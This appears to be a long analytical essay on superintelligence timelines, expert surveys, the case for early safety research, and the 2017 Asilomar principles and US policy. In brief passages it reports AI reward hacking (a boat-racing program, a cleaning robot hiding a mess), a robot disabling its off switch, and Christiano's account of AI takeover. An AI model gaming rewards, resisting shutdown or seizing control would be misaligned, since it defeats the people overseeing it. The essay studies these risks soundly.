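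Progress has also been slower than some forecasts predicted. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, described superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of the scenario's writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), measured real progress at about 65% of its pace, and later at about 75%.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that in 2027 some company will have AI researchers so good that it would rather keep them than the best human team. In August the boldest of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had seen only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company, Anthropic, and that estimate has a wide margin of error. Since the forecast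 moved by about a year in three months on one new measurement, it will probably move again.

Other experts have also brought their dates forward. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some now think superintelligence "may arrive as soon as next year". The words "may" and "as soon as" commit them to very little, since someone who saw a 5% chance of it could say the same.

### What expert opinion is worth

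Most of the people who received these surveys did not reply. Researchers who find the subject silly have less reason to answer, and the 2026 review warns that those who do may be unusually optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues found that people who replied had fewer citations on average (about 2,700 against 4,500) and had spent two and a half years less in research than people who did not. These differences probably didn't distort the forecast dates, because neither citations nor seniority had much to do with when a respondent expected AI to overtake people. But nobody could check whether the two groups held different opinions.

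Forecasts varied far more by where respondents had studied. Those with first degrees from Asian universities expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North American universities. Both groups read the same papers and attended the same conferences, so differences in technical knowledge are unlikely to explain the gap.

Researchers' employers may also influence their forecasts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Those staff can see unpublished results and have a financial interest in the technology, and they may have joined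 because they already believed in it. We can't tell from interviews which of these explains the difference.

Building AI and predicting its progress are also different skills. Müller and Bostrom asked which lines of research would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. Respondents could pick several, and 48% picked cognitive science, while 40% picked artificial neural networks, which have since produced most of the progress. Todd found that the superforecasters, who are skilled general forecasters, did worse than the AI experts. Expertise in AI evidently helps, but not enough to make anyone's predicted dates reliable.

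The surveys are more useful for testing claims about experts than claims about superintelligence. They refute Etzioni's headline, and they also refute the idea that researchers had agreed superintelligence was near. But forecasters usually earn trust by being right about similar events, and nothing similar to superintelligence has happened. The experts have some record on smaller milestones, but their errors were not all in the same direction. Anyone using that record to correct the 2016 survey's date of 2061 would have to decide whether doing every task is more like proving theorems, where the experts' dates were decades too late, or folding laundry, where they were too early.

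## Whether an uncertain and distant possibility justifies work now

Around 2017, people disagreed about what to do if nobody could say whether superintelligence was twenty years away or a hundred. From much the same facts, some concluded that it might be too early to do anything useful about it, and others that it might be too risky to wait.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known case for waiting. In a February 2015 interview, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said a Martian colony might be crowded and polluted in a few hundred years, and people there might be dying, but nobody can do anything productive about it today. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years,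 and he didn't know how to work on something so distant. Fortune (2016) reports that he repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference a year later. He didn't object to other people forming a committee to study the question, but said "I don't want to be on it".

Andrew Ng compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, claiming both that the danger is very far off and that nobody yet knows how to reduce it. The comparison makes both claims look obvious. It also makes waiting look safe, because a Mars colony would fill up slowly and people would see it happening. A takeoff that lasted months might give much less warning. Max Tegmark told Scientific American that people "screwed up a bunch of times" with fire and then invented the fire extinguisher, but that they should want to get human-level AI right the first time.

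Stuart Russell replied to Ng in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Russell's comparison is fairer in one way, because several companies were trying to build human-level AI, while nobody was trying to overcrowd Mars. But it doesn't address Ng's second claim. Engineers can design an air supply for Mars because they know what lungs need and what the Martian atmosphere contains, but nobody in 2017 knew as much about superintelligence.

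### Whether the subject is a distraction

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, had a different reason for putting the subject off. In *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), he agreed that nobody should assume an upper limit on what AI can do. But he was bothered by the suggestion that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he called "a distraction" from bigger and nearer problems. He was much more worried about job loss, and about a terrorist programming an AI to kill Americans, than about an AI deciding to do so by itself.

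The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) later tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* describes their three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination, or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but participants remained more worried about present harms, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

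Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has not led to lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1063 people. If one subject draws public attention away from the other, these everyday concerns probably draw it away from extinction.

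Reading a few headlines is different from deciding where to spend a career or a research budget, though, because a scientist who spends a year on superintelligence can't spend the same year on job loss. How much this tradeoff matters depends on how far the two kinds of work overlap. Job loss and the control problem have little in common. But ordinary software can also earn points in a way its makers didn't intend, as OpenAI's boat-racing program did, so work on that problem is relevant to both current systems and superintelligence.

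### Fifty or a hundred years

Sam Harris argued at Asilomar that even fifty or a hundred years might be too little time to prepare, and he spoke of the "illusion that the time horizon matters", according to Big Think. Calling it an illusion goes too far, because he was himself comparing the time horizon with the time that preparation takes.

Russell made the same point using the example of an asteroid. If astronomers found that a large asteroid would hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would say it was too soon to start work. The asteroid is an easier case than superintelligence, since astronomers could calculate the date and engineers would know roughly what to do.

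Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time from 20 to 100 years from now, and safety research takes 30 years. If researchers start today, they finish in year 30 and are late only if superintelligence arrives between years 20 and 30. That is 10 of the 80 possible years, or a 12.5% chance. If they start in 20 years, they finish in year 50, and the chance of being late rises to 30 in 80, or 37.5%. Waiting triples the chance of being late even though superintelligence is on average 60 years away, twice as long as the research takes.

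The example assumes that a year of research today is worth as much as a year later. Ng doubted this, and so did Toby Ord, although Ord took the danger seriously. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he compared the problem to nearsightedness, because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Early researchers may work on the wrong danger, or on the wrong part of it. Other people might have done the work anyway, or later tools might have made it easy. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

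The table shows how the example changes if researchers start today but their first 20 years of work are worth less than later years.

| Value of work in the first 20 years | Research finished | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
| Full value | Year 30 | 12.5% |
| Half | Year 40 | 25% |
| A tenth | Year 48 | 35% |
| Nothing | Year 50 | 37.5% |

If early work has only a tenth of its full value, twenty years of it reduce the chance of being late by only 2.5 percentage points. People could do better by saving the money and hiring twice as many researchers in year 20. If twice as many people finish in half the time, they would be ready in year 35, and the chance of being late would be about 19%. This is the best argument for waiting, better than the comparison with Mars. But it supports setting up a fund, which Ng and Weld did not propose.

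The case for working now also depends on whether research goes twice as fast with twice as many people. Ord gives the example of a skyscraper, where builders have to finish one storey before they can start the next. If safety research is like this, money can't make up for lost years. Ord is less certain of this than of anything else in the essay, and notes that business examples of such delays usually involve only a couple of years.

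Ord thought some early work was worth doing because it would keep its value whatever the danger turned out to look like. This included training people, gaining influence, and working out which problems matter. He thought an hour spent this way might be worth ten times as much early on as later. He also wanted some technical research to start early, partly to find out whether the risk was credible and partly to make the subject respectable. The postdoc at Asilomar who had been studying AI safety in secret is an example of why respectability mattered.

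In a note added later, Ord credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with another reason to start early. If superintelligence arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on safety by then, so each extra researcher will make more difference. It can therefore make sense to prepare for an early arrival more than its probability alone would suggest.

### Research on a machine that nobody has designed

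Some sceptics held that safety research is useless until people know how the machine works. Michael Littman, for example, compared it to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars.

If this is strictly true, it is more alarming than reassuring. Suppose again that safety takes 30 years of useful work, but that a year of research counts as a full year only in the last ten years before superintelligence arrives, and as a tenth of a year before then. Even if superintelligence took a hundred years, researchers who started today would have done only 19 of the 30 years' worth of work when it arrived. They could finish in time only if the builders stopped just before reaching superintelligence and let them catch up, or if the work went much faster once the machine was there to study.

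Nick Bostrom now thinks safety research would go faster once an AGI exists. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes moderate progress before then, very fast progress for some weeks or months afterward, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them, and fairly fast progress for about another year, after which the easy discoveries run out. These lengths are guesses, and the whole argument for a short pause at the end of development depends on them.

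In at least one case, early safety research has proved useful for machines whose design the researchers didn't know. In June 2017, more than five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a program on people's judgments of which of two attempts was better. They tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard way to train chatbots.

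It is less clear that they made superintelligence safer. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, describe the method as a temporary band-aid, because it rewards a model for answers that people like, which may not make it want what they want. The method also made chatbots much better products, which may have sped up the race to build stronger ones. We also can't tell from one success how much early work was wasted. The off-switch design that excited people at Asilomar, for instance, has had far less influence on how companies train their models.

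### Small chances of a very large loss

Many advocates of early work relied on expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. A piece of safety work is worth paying for if:

reduction in probability × size of the loss > cost of the work

About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017. Suppose AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone, the median probability that researchers gave for an extremely bad outcome in a 2016 survey. Suppose also that a billion dollars of research would lower that chance to 4.95%. The research would then save 3.75 million lives on average, at about $270 each. American government agencies at the time were willing to spend up to around $10 million to prevent one death.

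This calculation counts only people alive in 2017. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, from the Global Priorities Institute, a research group in Oxford, likewise points out that a person can worry about AI on ordinary cost-benefit grounds without giving special weight to the distant future.

The hundredth is the weakest number, because nobody could measure how much a billion dollars of research would reduce the danger. Ng's view implies that in 2015 the reduction would have been close to nothing. By the $10 million standard, the research is still worth its price if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 75 million, but nobody can tell a reduction that small from no reduction, or from a slight increase.

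A common objection is that a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss can justify anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to bring back a magical fortune tomorrow. You don't believe him, so he keeps increasing the promised sum until even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is worth more than the wallet. If you decide purely by multiplying the probability by the payoff, you have to hand the wallet over. This reasoning is mistaken somewhere, though philosophers disagree about where.

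Most of the well-known advocates did not rely on tiny probabilities. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who spoke at Asilomar, put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," as quoted in *Transcript of a presentation on catastrophic risks from AI*. Ord later put the risk from AI that doesn't share human aims at about 10% this century, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). People buy fire insurance against much smaller risks. These estimates were not tiny, though they may have been wrong, and Legg himself said that nobody had a good one.

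The objection applies better to arguments that rest on the risk not being zero, as Bart Selman's partly did. Almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero, so a nonzero risk alone can't show that AI deserves more attention than, say, an asteroid.

Any one project may also have only a tiny effect, even if the danger is large. This is less troubling than Pascal's mugging, because it is true of most work on big problems. One inspector is very unlikely to prevent an air crash in a given year, but airlines are right to employ inspectors. But airlines can show from crash records that inspection works, while safety researchers have no record of superintelligences to learn from.

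Arguments that count future generations face another difficulty. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in every century, it can expect to survive for four more centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely raises the figure to five. If the risk is 1% a century, the figures are 99 and 100, so making one century safe adds one century in both cases. The benefit is enormous only if the risk later falls to a very low level. Many advocates assume it will, because they think a safe superintelligence would protect people from other dangers, but that assumption needs its own defence. This difficulty does not affect the calculation for people alive today.

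### Musk, Zuckerberg and what each was arguing about

Elon Musk wanted regulation as well as research. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, reports that on 15 July 2017 Musk asked a meeting of American state governors for rules that were "proactive" instead of reactive. He wanted regulators to tell every company to pause and make sure its AI was safe. If only one company paused, he said, its shareholders would ask why it was falling behind.

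In a live video later that month, Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's views irresponsible and said he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios". On 25 July Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

Musk replied with an insult that didn't answer the argument. Zuckerberg's fear that panic would hold back things like self-driving cars was a reasonable objection to rules that slow AI down, because delays deprive people of the benefits. It has little force against research into AI's risks, which doesn't delay the cars. Musk seems to have agreed with him about the cars. Metz reports that a few weeks after their dinner in 2014, Musk phoned Yann LeCun and asked for names of good AI researchers to work on Tesla's self-driving project, and that in 2018 he criticised journalists for ignoring the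 deaths that such technology could prevent. Musk could consistently want safe cars soon and superintelligence late, but regulators would have had to distinguish between the two in 2017, when nobody knew which research would lead to superintelligence.

Research, regulation and a halt need separate arguments because they impose different burdens. Research costs money and takes some people's time. Regulation also affects everyone who makes or uses the products it covers, and lawmakers have to know what to regulate. A halt gives up all the benefits of further progress for as long as it lasts, and it may fail if one country refuses to join. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Conn that people should prepare for the most capable AI possible, as cryptographers prepare for the worst case, and that if this was wrong "we will still be in great shape". That is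 roughly true if preparing means paying for research, but not if it means giving up a useful technology for decades.

Harris's argument about time most directly supports research, but it can also support a halt to AI development. In the first version of the timing example, a ten-year halt would move the earliest arrival from year 20 to year 30, and researchers who started today would always finish in time. The halt would help only if they could make progress without new systems to study. If Ord and Bostrom are right that researchers learn most when the machine is near, a halt in 2017 would have given them extra time when it was least useful.

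Bostrom's 2026 paper also tries to calculate the cost of delay. About 170,000 people die every day, so ten years of delay means about 620 million deaths, many of which a safe superintelligence might have prevented. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would cure ageing and give them 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it immediately makes the average life longer than never building it whenever:

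(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

These limits are so high largely because of what Bostrom leaves out. He counts only people now alive, so human extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone living today. His simple model also treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40, although he notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. His fuller models account for this reluctance and for the option of waiting until the technology is safer. In them, the best choice is usually a delay of months or a few years, or longer if the risk is high and falls slowly. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström reads the paper as an argument for rushing, a position he calls "abhorrent". Bostrom's focus on how short a pause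 should be probably surprised many readers of his earlier book, *Superintelligence*.

### The argument in 2026

Hardly anyone now talks about timelines of hundreds of years. Ord's *Broad Timelines* cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that timelines have shortened. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines expected human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, and people with "long" ones didn't foresee it in the next 30. By 2026, many people with long timelines expected it in 10 or 20 years.

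Ord's median estimate is 2038 for AI that could take over the world and would double the pace of science. But he gives a 10% chance that it will come within about three years and a 10% chance that it will take more than a century. He told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out its arrival in nine months. He doesn't think this uncertainty entitles anyone to pick the date they prefer. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't act as though it won't erupt just because an eruption is unlikely.

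He wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival. He suspects that AI safety specialists may already be doing too much of this and neglecting work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field. In 2014 he advised leaving most of the specific research until the danger was closer and easier to see. For anyone who thinks superintelligence may be a few years away, the time for that research has come.

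Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are the nearest successors to the 2017 sceptics, but they don't recommend waiting. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI was a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, not a separate species. All three also call AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously enough to test for it. So far, expert reviewers have rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote for these tests.

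They doubt that AI will change society as fast as its abilities grow. AI may find new drugs quickly, for example, but testing a drug on patients takes years, so they ask how people could make testing faster. They think slowing AI down can give people valuable time, but object when protecting the status quo becomes the goal. Above all, they want work on institutions and on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, which they call the most neglected defence.

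Much of the work on resilience is useful whenever superintelligence arrives, or even if it never does, which is an advantage Ord would recognise. Secure software and pandemic defences help against a terrorist with an AI, one of Weld's worries, but they would probably help less against a machine that was better than people at nearly everything. Kapoor and colleagues think slow human organisations will limit what such a machine can do. If they are wrong, people will still need a way to control the machine itself.

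In 2018, Paul Christiano expected a slow takeoff. On 9 November 2026, opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him describing a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and making the decisions that matter, while a person who wanted to stop them would have as much chance as one person against the American military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano said it was reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover. Wells's subtitle attributes to him the claim that AI will probably kill most of us, which is stronger than what Wells quotes.

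A week later he gave more figures on a podcast (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), putting the chance of a takeover within a year at about 10% and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down. These are one person's judgments, based partly on METR's shaky estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up. But he helped invent the training method that most chatbots use and has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so nobody can dismiss him as a philosopher or a writer with no part in AI research, which is how Oren Etzioni dismissed Musk's supporters in 2018.

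If Christiano is even roughly right, there is no longer time for thirty years of safety research, and the debate shifts from research to slowing AI development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. He thinks this would take at least some months, possibly six to twelve. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI, and admitted that few people share his view.

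Bostrom would rather move quickly now and pause at the end, when there is a finished system to study. Christiano favors stopping sooner, arguing that with today's security, someone could steal the model or methods of a company that paused at the end and continue the work themselves.

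## How the question was framed in principles, funding and government policy

Christiano called for a halt in 2026, warning of a danger that leading AI researchers had judged unlikely in 2009. AAAI, the main American association for AI research, had set up a panel in 2008 to consider where the field might lead. Its chairs were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman, who later sat on the Asilomar stage.

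### The AAAI panel

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of machines on a large scale. One of its three groups proposed telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to nearer problems. Another group listed some of these problems, including privacy, machines that cannot explain their reasoning, and criminals who might use AI to write better computer viruses.

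The interim report gives no probability for the radical outcomes and hardly any argument that they are unlikely. Some panellists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion", partly so that people could understand how likely one was. It was early to reassure the public while panellists still wanted the term defined, although the panel may have found every version of the idea implausible.

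The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009, partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to set rules for a fast-moving technique. Horvitz and Selman thought the resemblance was limited. The biologists had recently stopped some of their experiments and needed rules urgently, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and the report mentions Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name.

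The panel did want more research on how to verify what complex software will do. Safety researchers later asked for much the same thing, but the panel presented it as good engineering and did not suggest that anyone's survival depended on it.

### The White House report of 2016

In 2016 the White House science office asked for comments on AI, and in October it published a report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes both at length. AAAI wrote in its submission that most AI researchers were "skeptical about the prospects" of superintelligent AI as Bostrom described it, and that nobody should curtail AI research because of "false perceptions of threat". "Skeptical" could mean that superintelligence is impossible, distant or not worth studying yet. A few months earlier, AAAI had sent Etzioni's survey to its Fellows,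 and only a quarter of those who replied had chosen "never".

Other submissions varied in how seriously they took the risk. The US Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient, though Russell's coffee robot would not have to be sentient to disable its off switch. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wanted doomsday scenarios kept to "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". But a respondent from Boeing wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

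The government committee behind the report agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that worries about superintelligence "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". Its main argument, which did not depend on the date, was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the worries were justified. It said the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund some research on longer-term ones.

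Two of the submissions support this argument. Bostrom's institute listed four research topics for addressing long-term concerns, including reward hacking, in which a program finds an unintended shortcut to a high score. X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, listed the same topic as a way to make better products, giving the example of a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of removing it. A government could fund that research without deciding whose reason was better.

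The argument works only for policies that both sides want. Someone who agrees with Christiano that there is about a 50% chance of a takeover within three years wants companies to slow down, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary does not. In 2016 few people were proposing a halt, so the committee could treat the policies each side wanted as nearly identical.

That autumn, President Obama told *Wired* it would be prudent to think about benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". He thought that if it took three or five decades to arrive, later generations would see it coming and work out what to do. This assumes that people will recognise the signs in time to act on them.

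Researchers whom the White House consulted had suggested three kinds of sign of progress towards human-level AI: a system that could handle broad, loosely structured work, such as a robot that did all the housework as well as a person; a single method that replaced several specialised ones; and a program that could apply what it had learned to new kinds of task. The second has since appeared in language models, which use the same method for translation, programming and mathematics. No government had said what it would do when such a sign appeared.

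MIRI, which existed because of worries about superintelligence, called the report "very promising". MIRI could welcome the recommendation to fund long-term research, and AAAI could welcome the refusal to base policy on superintelligence.

### Drafting the Asilomar Principles

Three months later, the Future of Life Institute asked the people at its conference to agree on a list of principles for AI. The process, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), had several stages:

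- The organisers read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and made a long list of opinions about how to manage it.
- They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of principles.
- They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list substantially.
- At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added principles, and sometimes wrote rival versions of the same one.
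- All the attendees then voted on each version, and the organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% supported it.

Twenty-three principles passed. Scott Alexander described most of the drafts on Slate Star Codex as "generic platitudes". At his table, a Harvard professor led a calm discussion to what seemed the obviously right answer. Friends at other tables reported everything from eye-rolling to deep emotional investment, and his girlfriend told him that some groups nearly came to blows.

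A rule requiring 90% agreement favours platitudes. If 60% of the attendees had wanted to slow AI down and 40% had not, neither "slow down" nor "don't slow down" could have passed, so the list would have omitted the question. When a group wrote two versions of a principle, the vaguer one probably had a better chance of passing.

Attendees voted on each principle separately, so the rule also doesn't mean that 90% of them agreed with the whole list. With about 150 people voting, a principle could pass even if 15 rejected it. Over 23 principles, that allows 345 rejections, more than two per person, so every attendee could have disagreed with at least one adopted principle.

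### The five longer-term principles

The first eighteen of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover topics such as research funding, privacy, the use of AI in courts, and weapons. The last five, headed "Longer-term Issues", bear most directly on superintelligence. The table summarises these five and adds a reply to each that would have let a sceptic of the time sign it.

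| Principle | What it asks for | How a sceptic could sign it |
|---|---|---|
| 19. Capability Caution | No strong assumptions about upper limits on AI | "I don't know the limit, but we are nowhere near it" |
| 20. Importance | Care and resources to match the change that advanced AI could bring | "That change is far off, so it needs little care now" |
| 21. Risks | Planning in proportion to the expected impact of each risk | "The probability is tiny, so the expected impact is small" |
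| 22. Recursive Self-Improvement | Strict safety and control measures for AI designed to improve or copy itself rapidly | "Nobody has such a system" |
| 23. Common Good | Superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity | "Nobody is building it" |

The last two replies are much weaker in 2026. AI agents now do part of the work of building new models, and several companies openly aim at superintelligence. But principle 22 applies to systems "designed to" improve themselves, so a company could argue that it designed its model to write code and that people still decide what to do with it. The principle also doesn't specify which measures are strict enough or who should impose them.

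Under capability caution, one of the five principles, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is no consensus. Etzioni could have agreed to that in 2016 without changing his views, since he was mainly arguing that superintelligence was too far away to worry about. An advocate of safety research could cite the same principle against anyone who called superintelligence impossible.

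Other people soon stated the principle more strongly. In a follow-up article for the institute, Conn wrote that it is safer to assume there are no upper limits, so "anything is possible and we need to plan accordingly". Gizmodo described the principle as a warning never to underestimate the potential power of advanced AI. Neither version follows from the original. Not knowing the upper limits is a reason to avoid assuming they are low, but it doesn't justify assuming there are none. Conn's version is also open to Rodney Brooks's complaint about machines that are "powerful without limit", because nobody can plan for a machine that can do anything.

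The original is also one-sided. It warns against strong assumptions about upper limits, but not against strong assumptions that AI will pass the human level or will do so soon, even though its stated reason, "There being no consensus", applies equally to those.

### Why people supported capability caution

The Future of Life Institute interviewed fifteen researchers about the principles and listed the interviews in its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*. Everyone Conn asked about the capability caution principle more or less agreed with it, but for very different reasons.

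Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, pointed out that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined the present. Because prediction is so hard, he thought it better to be cautious. Conn's question about this principle also prompted Yampolskiy's advice to prepare for the most capable AI possible and Weld's complaint about a distraction.

Guruduth Banavar, a vice president at IBM, supported the principle, saying, "I don't want artificial limits on how advanced AI can be." He seems to have equated assuming a limit with imposing one, which would make the principle an argument for continuing to advance AI. His IBM colleague Francesca Rossi also saw no upper limit, but on what people and machines could do together. She preferred systems that add to human intelligence over ones that replace it.

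Ermon's and Yampolskiy's reasons support spending more on safety, while Banavar's supports building more capable machines. The principles now have 5,720 signatures. This is good evidence that many people found the wording acceptable, but a count can't distinguish between these reasons, so it is poor evidence of what the signers wanted anyone to do.

Interviews on other principles follow the same pattern. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a law professor, endorsed the principle that advanced AI could profoundly change life on Earth, but added that the change would come before AI was "advanced". Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, gave a reason close to Bostrom's for wanting machines to share human values. She thought robots would try to do whatever people told them to, rather than revolt, so people had to ask for the right thing. Rossi wanted the same principle to cover systems that only advise a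 person, which have nothing to do with a robot uprising.

### Respectability and money

Slate Star Codex called the conference "a coming-out party for AI safety research". One of the best-received talks, on breaking the taboo around the subject, included the story of a postdoc and a professor who had each been studying it in secret. Each needed assurance that the other would not laugh, rather than new evidence about superintelligence, and the applause from a room full of prestigious researchers provided it. In Yudkowsky's terms, the conference acted partly as a fire alarm, though only for the people who were there.

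Funding had already begun to have the same effect. In July 2015, six months after Musk's donation, the institute divided about $7 million among 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. The projects ranged from AI's effects on the economy and human control of weapons to the goals of superintelligent systems, so a researcher could take the money without believing that superintelligence was near, or even possible. The grants also gave people a reason their colleagues would respect for discussing the subject. Alexander heard attendees talk about the "lucrative grants" they had won.

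Nobody can say how much of the new interest came from the arguments and how much from the money. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol between the grants and the conference, and its win would probably have drawn some researchers to the subject anyway. The grants could also have biased researchers, since people paid to study a danger have a reason to keep finding it serious.

### Who chose the question

A principle could pass with 90% of the votes at the conference and still have little support outside it. Blue and Hogan list well-known critics of the AI industry who did not attend, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini. The organisers published the talks, but the public had no part in choosing their topics.

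Blue and Hogan also think the 1975 model suits AI less well than it suited genetics. The biologists were mostly publicly funded, and they discussed laboratory hazards that they understood. Musk, by contrast, was a sponsor of the 2017 Asilomar meeting, and he and Hassabis both sat on the panel. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, later warned that once company scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for this kind of self-regulation. By 2000, participants in an anniversary meeting, many of whom had organised the 1975 meeting, had decided that meeting was no longer an appropriate model even for biology, citing commercial interests and the polarised dispute over genetically modified food.

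The text of the principles partly supports this criticism. The 23 principles include no call for a new law or a regulator. Principle 5 is that developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and principle 3 is that researchers and policy-makers should have a "constructive and healthy exchange". A company could sign all of them without accepting any outside check on what it did. Blue and Hogan also point out that the privacy principle covers data that people generate, but not data that others collect about them.

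Blue and Hogan are less convincing when they argue that the principles divert attention from present harms. Most of the principles are not about superintelligence, and several concern harms people were already discussing in 2017. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also found that headlines about catastrophe did not make people less worried about discrimination and other present problems. Blue and Hogan may still be right about who gets meeting invitations and grants, which the experiments did not measure.

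Some readers of Slate Star Codex raised the opposite objection to Asilomar. One wrote that the 1975 rules had only delayed research, because the danger turned out to be almost nil. Another replied that caution had been sensible, since biologists at the time could barely tell what most genes did. The argument about superintelligence is essentially the same, except that people now know how dangerous the genetics research was.

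### Doubt as a political tool

Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, worried about how people might use the sceptics' arguments. He wrote two papers on this in 2018 and summarised them in his institute's *October Newsletter*. The first begins with cigarette companies, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer, and that governments should therefore not regulate it yet. Oil companies and others later did the same with acid rain and global warming. They did not have to prove their products safe as long as the question stayed open.

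Baum thought superintelligence would suit this strategy unusually well. The people who know most about AI often work for companies that would lose money from regulation, and some of these companies also run the search engines and social networks through which people would hear about the issue. Observation also can't easily settle the matter in advance.

He found only hints of this in 2018. Most sceptics seemed honest to him, and nobody was running advertising campaigns. He suspected that some academics played down superintelligence to protect their field, because exaggerated promises had led to funding cuts before. AAAI's submission to the White House fits that description, since it moved from "most researchers are skeptical" to "don't curtail research", but its writer may simply have believed it. Neither motive is evidence about whether superintelligence is possible.

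The second paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018), recommends putting more weight on preventing the spread of misinformation than on correcting it, because psychologists have found that false beliefs are hard to correct once people hold them. This is reasonable advice about tobacco, where the facts are known, but it is harder to apply to superintelligence, because somebody would have to decide which claims are misinformation. In 2009 the AAAI panel thought that the public needed correcting about the chance of radical outcomes, and it had in mind people who expected roughly the outcomes that worried Baum.

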